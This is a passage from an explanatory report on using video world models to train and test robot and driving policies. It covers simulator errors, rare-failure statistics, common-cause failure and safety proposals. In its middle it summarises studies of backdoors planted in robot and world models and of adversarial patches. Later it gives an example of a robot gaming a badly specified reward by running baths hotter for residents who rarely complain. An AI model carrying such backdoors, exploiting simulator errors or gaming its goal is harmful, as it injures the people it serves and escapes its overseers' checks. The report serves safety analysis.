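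Video models still make errors that a policy could exploit. In *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*, Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025) tested a robot policy after adding random noise to its actions. With a little noise, the policy succeeded 9 per cent of the time in LIBERO, the conventional simulator they used as the reference, but 50 per cent of the time in their world model. The world model tended to predict false successes when the actions were unlike those in its training data, and a policy in training often tries such actions.

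The best check is to test the finished policy outside the world model it was trained in. *WorldArena 2.0* (2026) builds this into a benchmark. Developers train a world model and a scoring model on data from a simulator, freeze both, and use them to train a policy. They then run the policy in the original simulator. If it does much worse there, it has probably learned to exploit errors in the models. Without such a separate test, errors in a model that both trains and grades a policy can go unnoticed.

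### Estimating the model's own uncertainty

Another defence is to estimate how uncertain each prediction is and have the planner avoid plans that rely on uncertain ones. A prediction can be uncertain because the world is unpredictable, as when a lorry might either pull away or stay put, or because the model has seen too little relevant data.

Running one model many times shows how much its predictions vary, but it may not reveal gaps in the training data. A model trained only on safe driving could predict that the car stays on the road in all 100 runs. A common solution is to train an ensemble, which is several copies of a model that start from different random weights. Their predictions are usually similar where there is plenty of training data and differ more where there is little.

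In *MOPO* (2020), Yu, Thomas and colleagues used an ensemble to make a policy more cautious:

adjusted reward = predicted reward − λ × uncertainty

The number λ sets how cautious the policy is. With λ at 2, a plan with a predicted reward of 10 and an uncertainty of 4 scores 2 (10 − 2 × 4). A familiar plan with a predicted reward of 6 and an uncertainty of 1 scores 4 (6 − 2 × 1), so the policy chooses it. The method did well on simulated control tasks.

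Uncertainty estimates are least reliable on unfamiliar inputs, where people most need them. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues (2019) tested several methods on image and text classifiers. All of them got worse as the inputs became less like the training data, though ensembles generally held up best. But the copies in an ensemble share their training data, so they can all make the same mistake. Ensembles also take a lot of memory and computation, since five copies of Cosmos 3 Super would have 320 billion parameters.

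Yang and colleagues' driving test gives a more direct result. Vista, an earlier driving model, rates a plan by how little its predictions vary when it repeats them. When that rating was used to choose between the two policies, the score was 59.2, better than always using the same policy but worse than averaging the two, which scored 66.8.

Developers can also calibrate a model against reality, for example by comparing its predictions with 1,000 real drives and finding the error margin that covers 95 per cent of those drives. The margin should hold for similar drives, but it may not hold if a new policy takes the car into different situations. High uncertainty is a good reason for a robot to slow down or ask for help, but low uncertainty is weak evidence that an action is safe.

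### Testing robot policies inside a world model

The most encouraging evidence comes from studies that run the same policies both in a world model and on real robots. In the simulated runs, the policy and the world model take turns, as in Waymo's simulations. A person or an AI model then watches the video and judges whether the robot succeeded.

Google DeepMind adapted its video generator Veo 2 to simulate a two-armed robot. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) compares the simulator's predictions with more than 1,600 real trials of eight versions of a robot policy on five tasks. The simulator ranked the policies accurately, but its predicted success rates were too low.

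The team also changed the scenes by adding coloured cloths, soft toys or unfamiliar objects to pick up. For the best policy, the simulator correctly predicted that unfamiliar objects would cause the most trouble and soft toys the least. Each episode lasted only eight seconds, and the simulator had difficulty simulating contact, especially with small objects. In one video, an object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling something else.

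Most of these studies report a Pearson correlation, which measures how closely the relationship between two sets of numbers fits a straight line. If four policies succeed 20, 40, 60 and 80 per cent of the time, and a model predicts 10, 20, 30 and 40 per cent, the correlation is a perfect 1, although every prediction is half the real figure. A high correlation is therefore good evidence about which policy is better, but not about how often a policy will fail.

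| World model | What the test covered | Correlation | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veo 2, adapted for robots | Best policy under different scene changes | 0.86 | Real success rates |
| WorldGym | Several robot policies | 0.78 | Real success rates |
| RoboWorld | 8 policies, 4,186 simulated trials | 0.989 | RoboArena scores |
| Runway's GWM-1 | 8 policies, 1,450 simulated trials | 0.95 | Real results from RoboArena tasks |

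The WorldGym figure comes from Papernotes' *WorldGym*, a summary of the later version of Quevedo's study. In that version, also titled *WorldGym*, Quevedo, Sharma and colleagues compared the model with real robots and found that the model preserved the ranking of different policies, sizes and training checkpoints. One part of the test has 17 tasks with ten starting images each, according to *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026).

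Jeon and colleagues report the strongest result in the table, from trials of 30 seconds each. Their AI judge gave partial credit for progress made before the generated video went wrong. This is a sensible way to rank policies, but the score isn't a success rate. Runway's *Accelerating Robot Policy Evaluation* used human judges instead, about ten per video.

With only eight policies, a correlation of 0.95 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.74 to 0.99, by a standard calculation. The choice of policies also matters, because policies that differ greatly are easier to rank than several good ones. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* warns that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank one that reaches new situations or exploits the simulator's errors.

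The first version of Quevedo's study suggests that this is a real problem. On four sets of tasks, the original policy succeeded 91, 72, 56 and 47 per cent of the time in LIBERO, while the world model predicted 69, 56, 28 and 16 per cent. The world model ranked the task sets correctly, and also ranked the noisy policies correctly against each other. But it predicted an average of only 42 per cent for the original policy, which averaged 67 per cent in LIBERO, and 50 per cent for the slightly noisy policy. It therefore wrongly ranked the slightly noisy policy above the original, although its estimate for the noisy policy had a standard error of 15 points.

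Some of the underestimation may have come from the judge, GPT-4o. When Quevedo and colleagues showed it recordings of real robots succeeding, it marked 19 per cent as failures.

Other models err in the opposite direction. Ma and colleagues built a benchmark from 2,989 recordings of real robots doing eight tasks. They collected 324,000 short generated clips from a public competition, joined them into full attempts at a task, and had people score how well each attempt matched reality. In a separate test on four tasks, the competition models often predicted too many successes. Ma and colleagues' own model, GigaWorld-1, came closer to the real success rates.

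They also report that GigaWorld-1 beat a strong rival by 14.9 per cent, but this figure is an average of six automatic measures, including image quality, and doesn't measure agreement with real success rates. Some automatic measures can be misleading. Models with steadier backgrounds tended to match reality less closely, partly because a video in which nothing moves has a perfectly steady background.

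Since some models predict too few successes and others too many, developers can't apply one standard correction. Accuracy also varies between camera views of the same scene. When NVIDIA compared Cosmos 3's predicted video with a simulator's, the PSNR was 23.19 decibels for a fixed camera but only 17.33 for the wrist camera, so the wrist view had nearly four times the squared error. The wrist camera moves with the arm and has the closest view of the gripper touching an object, where a small error can mean that the robot drops the object instead of holding it.

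### How much a clean record proves

Even in an accurate simulator, it takes a very large number of trials to show that a failure is rare. If a system fails in a fraction p of independent trials, the chance that it completes n of them without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3/n, the limit given earlier for robots. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that a system fails less than once in a million trials therefore takes about three million trials without a failure.

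Running three million trials on real robots would be impractical. Ma and colleagues cite an earlier evaluation in which 2,500 trials took 100 hours of human work, so three million would take 120,000 hours at that rate. Jeon and colleagues ran 4,186 simulated trials in 100 hours on one H100 chip, so three million would take about 72,000 chip-hours. A large company could easily afford that much computing, which would take three days on 1,000 chips.

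The harder problem is knowing whether the simulator would have shown the failure. Let s be the share of real failures that also happen in the simulator. After n simulated trials without a failure, the upper limit on the real failure rate is about

3 / (n × s)

If the simulator reproduces one failure in ten, three million trials without a failure support an upper limit of only one in 100,000 on the real failure rate. If it always shows a dangerous manoeuvre ending safely, as some driving models do, the trials provide no evidence about that danger.

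Engineers need real failures to measure s, the share of real failures that a simulator reproduces. To be 95 per cent confident that s is at least 90 per cent, they would need 29 real failures, and the simulator would have to reproduce all of them. If failures happen once in a million trials, collecting 29 would take about 29 million real trials. Engineers can stage accidents on a test track instead, but then they have to assume that the simulator handles real accidents as well as staged ones.

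False alarms can also hide real failures. If the world model invents a crash in one trial out of 1,000, three million trials would contain about 3,000 invented crashes. A policy that really fails once in a million trials would add about three more, which someone would have to find among the rest. The trials must also be varied, because running the same 80 scenes thousands of times each doesn't produce three million independent tests.

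A small number of real trials can correct a simulator's estimate of an ordinary success rate:

corrected rate = simulated rate + average (real − simulated) in paired trials

If thousands of simulated trials give a success rate of 42 per cent, and real robots do 25 points better than the simulation in 100 paired trials, the corrected rate is 67 per cent. In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) tested this correction with a conventional physics simulator and needed 20 to 25 per cent fewer real trials. The method can't do much to help estimate the rate of failures that occur once in a million trials, because 100 paired trials would almost certainly contain none.

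Searching for failures is a better use of a world model. The Gemini Robotics team generated scenes containing hazards and watched how the policy responded. The simulated robot touched a person's hand when asked to grab a red block quickly, and it closed a laptop with scissors still on the keyboard when asked to close it. The team then recreated both scenes with real props, and the real robot made the same mistakes. Engineers can confirm a failure like this with a few careful trials. If the search finds nothing, they still can't tell whether the policy is safe or the model is unable to show the danger.

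## What could go wrong if many industries depend on one model?

A simulated safety test is least useful when the simulator has the same blind spot as the robot it is testing. This can easily happen if both come from one world model. If several industries build on that model, the same mistake could appear in cars, factories and hospitals at about the same time. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when several systems fail together because they share a fault. The nuclear industry has studied these failures since the 1970s.

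### How a shared cause defeats a backup

Suppose a chemical plant has two pressure sensors, either of which can shut it down, and each fails once in 1,000 uses. If the failures are independent, both sensors fail together once in a million uses:

0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001

But one technician may have calibrated both sensors wrongly, or both may run the same faulty software. The beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975, allows for this with a single number, β. This is the share of a sensor's failures that have a common cause and disable every sensor at once. If each sensor fails with probability q, the chance that both fail is roughly

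[(1 − β)q]² + βq

With β at 0.1, the chance that both sensors fail together is 0.0009² + 0.0001, or about once in 10,000 uses. That is about 100 times the chance if their failures were independent. Nearly all of the risk comes from the shared failures, βq, so a third identical sensor would hardly help.

Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, report that a checklist in the safety standard IEC 61508 gives values of β, the share of a component's failures that also affect its backups, from 1 to 10 per cent for sensors. Those values are far too low for two copies of one neural network. Given the same picture, both copies will usually make the same mistake, so β is close to 100 per cent. Shorthill, Bao and colleagues (2022), in *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method*, adapted the approach to software in digital control systems. World models are too new for engineers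 to have the failure records needed to estimate β.

### When the test shares the fault

NVIDIA (2026) promotes Cosmos 3 as a generator of training data, a basis for world-action models, and a simulator for training and evaluating machines. A developer could use it for all three on the same robot.

The previous section described driving models that tended to show dangerous manoeuvres ending safely. Suppose a base model has this fault. The training videos it generates show sharp swerves that end well, so a policy trained on them may learn that swerving is safe. If the policy is a copy of the base model, it may have the fault before that training begins. The simulated test also shows the swerve ending safely, so the developer sees no sign of a problem.

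The beta-factor idea gives a sense of how much this matters. Let f be the chance that a policy has a dangerous fault and m the chance that an independent test misses it. Let c be the share of dangerous faults that the simulator has too, and therefore always misses. The chance that a faulty policy passes is

f × [c + (1 − c)m]

In an invented example, 1 per cent of policies have a dangerous fault, and the test misses 1 per cent of the faults that the simulator doesn't share with the policy. If the simulator shares no faults with the policy, one policy in 10,000 passes with a dangerous fault. If it shares a tenth of the faults, about 11 in 10,000 do. Running more simulations can't reduce this below ten in 10,000, because the test would still miss the shared faults.

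*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) similarly warns that when one AI model writes, protects and tests software, its tests are likely to miss the weaknesses it overlooked while writing.

Research on language models provides some evidence for this. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) had language models mark each other's answers. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because a judge marks a wrong answer as right whenever it would have made the same mistake. Some judges overrated models from their own company by an especially large amount. A world model used to test a policy's safety has the same weakness, since it has only its own predictions to compare the policy with.

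### Many users of one algorithm

Researchers use the term algorithmic monoculture when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The term draws on farming, where one disease can destroy a whole crop if the plants are all alike.

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved that monoculture can do harm even when nothing unexpected happens. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use a more accurate shared algorithm. The firms choose in random order, and each hires the highest-ranked remaining candidate on its list.

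If both firms use the algorithm, the firm that chooses second has to take the algorithm's second choice. If it used its own list, it could often hire its own first choice. Under the proof's assumptions, when two equally accurate lists disagree about who is best, the top candidate on either list is better on average than the second candidate on that list. At some levels of accuracy, each firm therefore does better by using the algorithm, whatever the other does, but they would hire better people overall if neither used it.

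This theorem gives little reason to worry about shared world models, because it depends on firms competing for the same people. Two delivery robots can both use a correct prediction about an icy pavement without either losing out. Even for hiring, *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) sets an upper limit on the loss in one type of market and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there.

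Systems that all fail in the same cases are a more relevant problem. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, measured this by comparing how often every system fails the same person with how often that would happen by chance:

homogenisation = observed rate of shared failure ÷ rate expected if failures were independent

If two systems each fail 10 per cent of people, and their failures are independent, they should both fail the same person 1 per cent of the time. If they actually do so 3 per cent of the time, the score is 3, because that is three times the expected rate. The two pressure sensors with a β of 0.1 would score about 100.

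In tests on loan and census data, training on the same examples usually made models' failures overlap more. Sharing a base model had mixed effects. On photographs of faces, the failures of models built on a shared base overlapped less than those of models trained from scratch on the face data. Bommasani and colleagues suspect that the base model's broader training kept the models built on it from learning quirks of the face data.

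Failures also overlapped more when developers left the base model unchanged and trained only a small addition than when they fine-tuned the whole model. In the language tests, a method that changed only 0.08 per cent of the base model's weights produced about as little overlap as full fine-tuning. The share of weights that two copies have in common is therefore a poor guide to how similarly they fail. The models tested were small classifiers, but the results support the claim that specialising a shared base creates some diversity.

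### Do rival models make the same mistakes?

Using models from different companies may add less variety than it seems. Kim and colleagues looked at multiple-choice questions that two language models both got wrong. Across 71 models, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked at random. In a larger set of 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent.

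Models from the same company tended to agree more, but so did more accurate models, even from different companies. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer more than 99.8 per cent of the time, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. Using one to check the other would have been almost useless.

AI agents trading in simulated financial markets showed a similar pattern. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) reports that two highly capable models from different companies were more correlated than two weak models from the same company.

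The cost of this correlation can be large. If N forecasters' errors have an average correlation of ρ, together they are worth about this many independent forecasters:

N / [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.68 between copies of the same language model. At that level, ten copies are worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. In one test, ten copies together were right 67.6 per cent of the time, no better than a single copy, which was right 70.2 per cent of the time.

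Deciding how much of this agreement is excessive takes some judgement. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, 2026) shows that the answer depends on how researchers expect independent models to behave and on which models and questions they include. For example, the 33 per cent baseline assumes that all the wrong answers are equally tempting. If one is much more tempting than the others, unrelated models may all choose it. For safety, why models make the same mistake matters less than the fact that they do, because a second model gives no protection if every driving model mistakes a reflection for a clear road.

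None of these studies tested world models, but rival world models may share some mistakes because their suppliers train on similar internet video and borrow each other's parts. For example, Cosmos 3 builds on two of Alibaba's models, and all four policies in the RoboLab comparison trained on DROID. But a video prediction can be wrong in many more ways than a multiple-choice answer, so rival world models may make the same mistakes much less often.

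Researchers could fairly easily measure whether different world models make the same mistakes. They could give several models the same recorded scenes and actions, including real collisions, and count how often the models miss the same collision.

### Faults that specialised copies inherit

The best evidence on inherited faults comes from experiments that plant them on purpose. A backdoor is a hidden fault that leaves a model working normally until a particular cue appears. *Inject Once Survive Later* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) planted backdoors in vision-language-action models, then fine-tuned the models on clean data as an ordinary user would.

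The backdoors survived fine-tuning. On real robots, the attack had a success rate of 79.8 per cent, based on how much the cue reduced the robot's success at its tasks. The rate for an earlier kind of backdoor was 36.6 per cent. Fine-tuning changed some parts of the network very little, so a fault in those parts was likely to remain.

A world model can also pass a fault to a policy that someone else trains from scratch inside it. In *When the World Lies*, Riaño, Abad and colleagues (2026) tampered with small world models and then trained new policies inside them, using only clean data. A simulated walking robot scored 961 normally but 42 when a particular cue appeared. The cue also reduced the score of a policy trained to run instead of walk, from 445 to 40. It made no difference when the world model had not been tampered with.

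Ordinary checks often missed the problem. Three of four tampered models gave results within the normal range for clean ones. Moderate retraining left the fault in place, and the robot scored 952 without the cue and 17 with it. Much heavier retraining removed the fault, bringing the scores to 670 and 648, but it also reduced the robot's normal performance by nearly a third. These were small simulated tasks, and Riaño and colleagues didn't test whether a cue in the physical world would work.

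In *BadDreamer*, Shuai, Xie and Zeng (2026) found a similar danger in driving. They tampered with 5 per cent of the clips used to fine-tune a driving world model, so that it predicted a clear road when a particular kind of rider was approaching. A separate planner, trained only on clean data, relied on those predictions. In 86.2 per cent of tests with the rider, the world model left the rider out of its prediction and the planner kept going. With a clean world model, this happened 12.5 per cent of the time. The study covered one driving system and checked its planned movements against recorded scenes, without letting it drive.

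A fault could spread even further through training data that the model generates. The 2026 survey *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI* points out that one compromised world model could produce many faulty training examples and so affect policies that share none of its weights. Checking which base model a robot uses would not show whether it was trained on such data.

Accidental faults may be easier to remove than ones that attackers design to last. But fine-tuning is likely to correct a mistake only if the new data contradicts it. If a company fine-tunes a driving model on its own recordings, they will contain very few crashes, so the model could easily keep a tendency to predict safe outcomes too often.

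Models can also have weaknesses that nobody planted. For example, a printed pattern in view of a robot's camera can make an otherwise sound model misread the scene. *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Xu, Koh and colleagues, 2025) showed that attackers can find such patterns using only a policy's vision encoder, which developers often reuse. Retraining the encoder made the weakest policy tested much harder to disrupt.

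Changing supplier may help more against this kind of attack than against ordinary mistakes. In tests on AI agents that use websites, *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution* (2026) found that an attack developed on one model worked 81.2 to 93.5 per cent of the time on closely related models, such as upgraded versions, but only 4.5 to 23.8 per cent of the time on models from other families.

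### Who depends on shared models now?

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that a small number of general-purpose models already support applications in healthcare, finance and education, which creates single points of failure. World models don't yet seem to have reached that stage, but companies are adopting them quickly.

When NVIDIA launched Cosmos 3 in June 2026, it named the robotics companies Agile Robots, Doosan Robotics, LG Electronics, Samsung and Skild AI as building on its Cosmos platform. It also named the carmaker Li Auto and five makers of video-analysis systems. A month later, ten Japanese organisations, including Fanuc, Hitachi, Kawasaki Heavy Industries, Sony and Yaskawa, said they intended to join NVIDIA's Cosmos Coalition, according to Evertiq's *Nvidia partners with Japan firms to advance physical AI* (2026).

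These lists show little about how much each company depends on Cosmos 3. The Cosmos platform includes datasets and software tools as well as models, so a listed company may not use Cosmos 3. NVIDIA doesn't say which companies use it for training data, control or testing, which version they have, or whether any machine they have sold relies on it. So nobody outside these companies can tell how many machines a fault in Cosmos 3 would affect.

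Some developers also rely on NVIDIA for other tools. *Nvidia Says Four Robot Makers Are Adopting Its Simulation Tools* (EconoTimes, October 2026) reported that ABB Robotics, Fanuc, KUKA and Yaskawa were building NVIDIA's simulation tools into their development work. Docca reports that NVIDIA launched GR00T 2 alongside new simulation software (Isaac Lab 3.0) and new benchmarks. A developer can now get a robot's policy, its training environment and its test from one company. That is less worrying than getting all three from one model, because a conventional physics engine doesn't share a neural network's weights, but the same company's assumptions could still affect all three.

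Waymo, Genie's best-known industrial user, doesn't say how many of its simulated miles come from the simulator based on Genie 3, or how much weight it gives the results when deciding whether new software is ready for the road.

### The case for sharing

Separate models would not necessarily be safer. Suppose 100 companies each use a model with a 1 per cent chance of a serious fault. On average, one company has a faulty model, whether or not they share the same one. But if they do share one, either every company has the fault or none does.

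| Arrangement | Chance that a given company has the fault | Average number of companies affected | Chance that all 100 are affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 independent models | 1% | 1 | Practically zero |
| One shared model, no better tested | 1% | 1 | 1% |
| One shared model, with a tenth of the risk | 0.1% | 0.1 | 0.1% |

The last row gives the strongest argument for sharing a model. One supplier can spend far more on testing than 100 small developers could separately, and when one user finds a fault, the supplier can fix it for everyone. Pooling results also helps to show that failures are rare. If ten companies each complete three million varied trials without a failure, each can show that its own model fails less than about once in a million trials. If they all use one model under similar conditions, the same 30 million trials can show that it fails less than about once in ten million.

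For many uses, sharing one model would be worth the risk of simultaneous failures. A fault that makes warehouse robots drop boxes does about the same total damage whether it hits one company every year or 100 companies at once every century. Simultaneous failures matter more when companies serve as each other's backup. If one robotaxi company has to stop its cars, passengers can use another, unless both depend on the same faulty model. Sharing is hardest to justify within a single safety system, where the backup must work when the main part fails.

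A single correction can reach every user most easily when the supplier runs the shared model, as Google does with Genie 4. The supplier can also release an update in stages, so that a new mistake doesn't reach everyone at once. Developers who have downloaded and specialised Cosmos 3 have to correct and retest each copy. Specialisation may make the copies fail in different ways, but it also makes repairs slower.

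Competition offers some protection too. Google, Runway, ShengShu and Wayve all develop alternatives to Cosmos, and many robots use policies that don't predict video. Runway isn't completely separate from NVIDIA, though, because it is a founding member of the Cosmos Coalition, whose members can use NVIDIA's models and training tools.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) reports that three companies have 80 per cent of the language-model market, but that most application developers keep a backup from another provider ready to use. A robot maker would find this harder, because it would have to adapt the backup to its own machine and test it. A backup also only helps if someone notices that the main model has failed.

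Rausand and Lundteigen note that some industries avoid diversity because different parts make a system more complicated and can lead to maintenance errors. A developer who can include only one independent component should probably make it the safety test, using real trials, a physics engine or a simulator built on a different base. In the earlier example with invented figures, a fully independent test would reduce the number of faulty policies that pass from 11 to 1 in 10,000.

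## Would a general world model make AI agents safer or more dangerous?

Developers can make an agent with a world model reject any plan that it predicts would hurt someone. But the same predictions make the agent better at reaching any goal, including a badly chosen one. The model improves safety only if it represents the harm and somebody has written a rule against that harm. In tests from 2025 and 2026, AI models were good at naming physical dangers but much worse at judging how an action would change them.

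*What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) imagines a care home in 2036 where humanoid robots get requests such as "Run me a bath—nice and toasty". The robots generate possible outcomes and pick the safest plan. Suppose a resident has nerve damage and can't feel when water is too hot. A bath at 40 degrees Celsius is pleasant, but one at 55 degrees can cause a serious burn within a minute.

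A rule about the robot's commands, such as "never turn the hot tap on fully", is easy to check, but it may not prevent a burn if somebody has set the boiler too high. A rule about outcomes, such as "no water above 43 degrees may touch the resident", covers every way of causing the burn, but the robot needs a world model to predict whether an action would break it. Several proposals for safer AI build on this idea.

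### Constraints built into the agent

In 2022 LeCun proposed an agent that would plan much as V-JEPA 2-AC does, by searching for the actions with the lowest predicted cost. *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* (2023) explains that part of the agent's cost module is hard-wired, so training can't change it, and the rest learns to estimate future costs.

LeCun (2024) wants such systems to be safe "by design, not by fine-tuning". In a 2025 post, LeCun gave submission to humans and empathy as examples of built-in guardrails, along with many simpler rules. One was not to swing an arm around near people, especially while holding a kitchen knife, according to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts*. LeCun's slides for an April 2026 lecture apply the guardrails at each step of a plan:

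total cost = task cost of the final state + guardrail costs of all the predicted states

Suppose the robot takes "toasty" to mean 55 degrees, so a bath at 40 has a task cost of 15 and a bath at 55 has a cost of 0. If the guardrail adds 1,000 to the cost of any bath predicted to cause a burn, the robot runs the bath at 40. The care home can also tighten the guardrail without retraining the world model.

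For this to work, the predicted state has to include the water's temperature. A JEPA's encoder may drop it, like the small warning light in the earlier example. If the encoder, E, gives both baths the same description, no guardrail can tell them apart:

if E(bath at 40°) = E(bath at 55°), then guardrail cost at 40° = guardrail cost at 55°

This could easily happen with a model trained on video, because the two baths may look the same. A thermometer would solve the problem only if a developer had thought of burns and made sure the encoder kept the reading.

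The AI safety researcher Steve Byrnes argues in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* that nobody knows how to write a cost function that would make an agent care about people. LeCun's 2022 paper suggests making human pain unpleasant for the agent and human joy rewarding. Byrnes considers one way to do this, in which people label videos for joy and pain, a network learns to predict their labels, and developers freeze the network inside the agent's cost module. The agent would then search for whatever gets a high score from the network, such as people on morphine drips thanking it.

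That example assumes an agent far more capable than any current robot, but the same weakness appears on a small scale in the bath example. A resident with nerve damage may smile in scalding water, and a network that scores comfort from faces would rate the bath highly. LeCun's simple guardrails, such as a temperature limit, are much more convincing than the proposal to build in empathy.

### Proving that a plan is safe

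*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) calls for stronger evidence of safety than tests can provide. In its approach, a world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, and a safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification or puts an upper limit on the chance that it doesn't.

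For the bath, the specification might be that the chance of water above 43 degrees touching the resident is less than one in a million. The world model would cover the taps, the boiler, the bath and the resident. A proof covers every combination of tap settings and boiler faults in the model, while tests can check only some of them.

The proof is only as reliable as the model, which has to include every effect that matters to the specification. Where the model can't predict something precisely, it should allow for the worst case. For instance, if it can't predict when the resident will step into the bath, it can allow for any moment, and the verifier then has to show that the water is safe throughout.

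Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would provide if they worked. The bath examples here are illustrations.

| Level | World model | Example for the bath |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, only assumptions implicit in the training data | A policy trained on recordings of people running baths |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | A video model that shows the bath filling |
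| 2 | Machine-learned causal models, tested against models made by people | An AI-written model of taps, heat and burns, compared with published research |
| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | The same model after engineers and doctors have checked it |
| 4 | Models proved to be sound simplifications of physical laws | A heat-flow model derived from physics |
| 5 | None, because the guarantee holds in every possible world | A proof that the software never sends a certain command |

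Cosmos 3 and Genie 4 would be at level 1, and their broad training makes them very hard to audit. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn a predictive model and a simpler symbolic version of it together, so that a verifier can work with the symbolic version. This is a promising way to get beyond level 1, but it is still a research plan.

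A small chance of error at each step also weakens the guarantee, just as it spoils long videos. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan proved safe for n steps should be safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

A bath that takes ten minutes to fill has 600 one-second steps. If the chance of error at each step is one in 1,000, the formula guarantees only a 55 per cent chance of safety. To guarantee that the chance of failure is below one in a million per bath, the chance of error at each step would have to be below about one in 600 million.

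One objection is that the world is too complicated to model this well. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the model can include its own uncertainty, and that every safety method relies on assumptions, which a world model at least makes explicit. They also argue that if AI can plan well enough to be a serious danger, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible.

That last argument is weaker than it looks. An agent can achieve its goal with a model that is accurate only about the things the goal depends on, but a safety model has to cover everything the agent might damage accurately. For example, a robot can fill a bath without knowing anything about nerve damage, which can stop a person from feeling that the water is too hot.

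The specification can be incomplete too. A proof that the resident won't be burned doesn't rule out slipping or drowning. For a household robot, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a specification that includes "ensuring no harm comes to humans", but they acknowledge that harm is very hard to define formally. Their plan for self-driving cars is more practical, because it adds monitors that check the model's assumptions during the drive and trigger a backup action if those assumptions fail. A bath robot could similarly shut off the tap whenever the thermometer reading differs from the model's prediction.

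### A model that only answers questions

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose a system with no goals in the world. Their "Scientist AI" has a world model that generates theories to explain data, and an inference machine that uses those theories to answer questions. It could help scientists with research or act as a guardrail for a separate agent. As a guardrail, it would estimate the probability of harm from each action the agent proposes, and the system would block the action if the risk were above a limit that people have set.

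The estimate combines all the plausible theories instead of relying on the best one:

p(harm | action, data) = sum over theories of p(theory | data) × p(harm | theory, action)

Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that the boiler's thermostat works, which would make the chance of a burn 0.1 per cent, and a 10 per cent chance that it is broken, which would raise the chance of a burn to 30 per cent. The combined risk is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.3, or about 3.1 per cent. A system that considered only the most likely theory would put the risk at 0.1 per cent and might let the robot go ahead. The Scientist AI would block the bath until somebody measured the water.

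This addresses the problem of overconfident predictions well, but only if the broken thermostat is among the theories and has a realistic probability. Bengio and colleagues expect the system to become safer with more computing power, because its training objective has a single best solution and more computing brings the system closer to it. But more computing can't make up for missing data. If nothing in the data suggests that the resident has nerve damage, even the best possible estimate may be too low.

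A prediction can also influence events, as an election forecast might. To prevent this, Bengio and colleagues would have the system predict events in an imagined world where it doesn't exist or has no effect. That should make it harder for the system to steer people through its answers. This approach doesn't make the agent itself any safer, so the guardrail still has to catch the agent's harmful plans.

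### Better predictions serve bad goals too

Keeping goals separate from predictions also makes the goals easy to replace. V-JEPA 2-AC, for example, works towards whatever picture the user supplies. Someone who wanted to scald the resident could use the care home's world model and reward burns instead of penalising them. A general model would support a wider range of harmful plans than a model of bathrooms, and the attacker wouldn't have to train it. Richens and colleagues proved that an agent that can achieve enough goals must have learned a world model, so keeping explicit world models away from agents wouldn't remove the danger.

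Goals can also be wrong by accident. Bengio and colleagues distinguish goals that people specify badly from goals that the agent learns wrongly, so that it behaves well in training but differently later. A more accurate world model can make a badly specified goal more harmful. Suppose a care home rewards its robot for hot baths and penalises only the burns that residents report. A robot that can't predict how people will react can't exploit this, but a robot with a better world model might predict that residents with nerve damage rarely complain, and run their baths hotter.

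*AI Finds A Way* (2026) argues that approximate definitions of safety "will almost certainly be vulnerable" to this kind of gaming, especially when other AI systems do the checking. That seems right for broad aims such as empathy or avoiding harm. The claim is too strong for a temperature limit enforced by a valve, because a robot can't get round the valve by finding a better plan.

An agent that predicts accurately can therefore still be unsafe. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026) reaches the same conclusion, because errors can also enter through sensors, memory, the scoring of plans or the robot's movements. *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI* lists the ranking of predicted futures as a separate security requirement. A robot could correctly predict the burn and still choose the hot bath because it gives too much weight to finishing quickly.

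People may not be able to spot the mistake in the plan. LeCun and Manyika discuss AI that would search for plans in an abstract continuous space instead of in language. Such a plan would be a series of long lists of numbers, and nobody could tell from them that the water will be at 55 degrees. Developers could train a decoder to report the temperature, but they would have to know in advance that it mattered. A world model that generates video is easier to inspect, though video won't show the temperature either.

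LeCun expects people to remain in charge of AI research assistants that solve individual problems better than people do. That will be much harder if people can't tell what an assistant's plan involves. Dalrymple and colleagues want models that people can understand, but accept that a model of human behaviour may not be both understandable and highly accurate.

### Do robots foresee harm?

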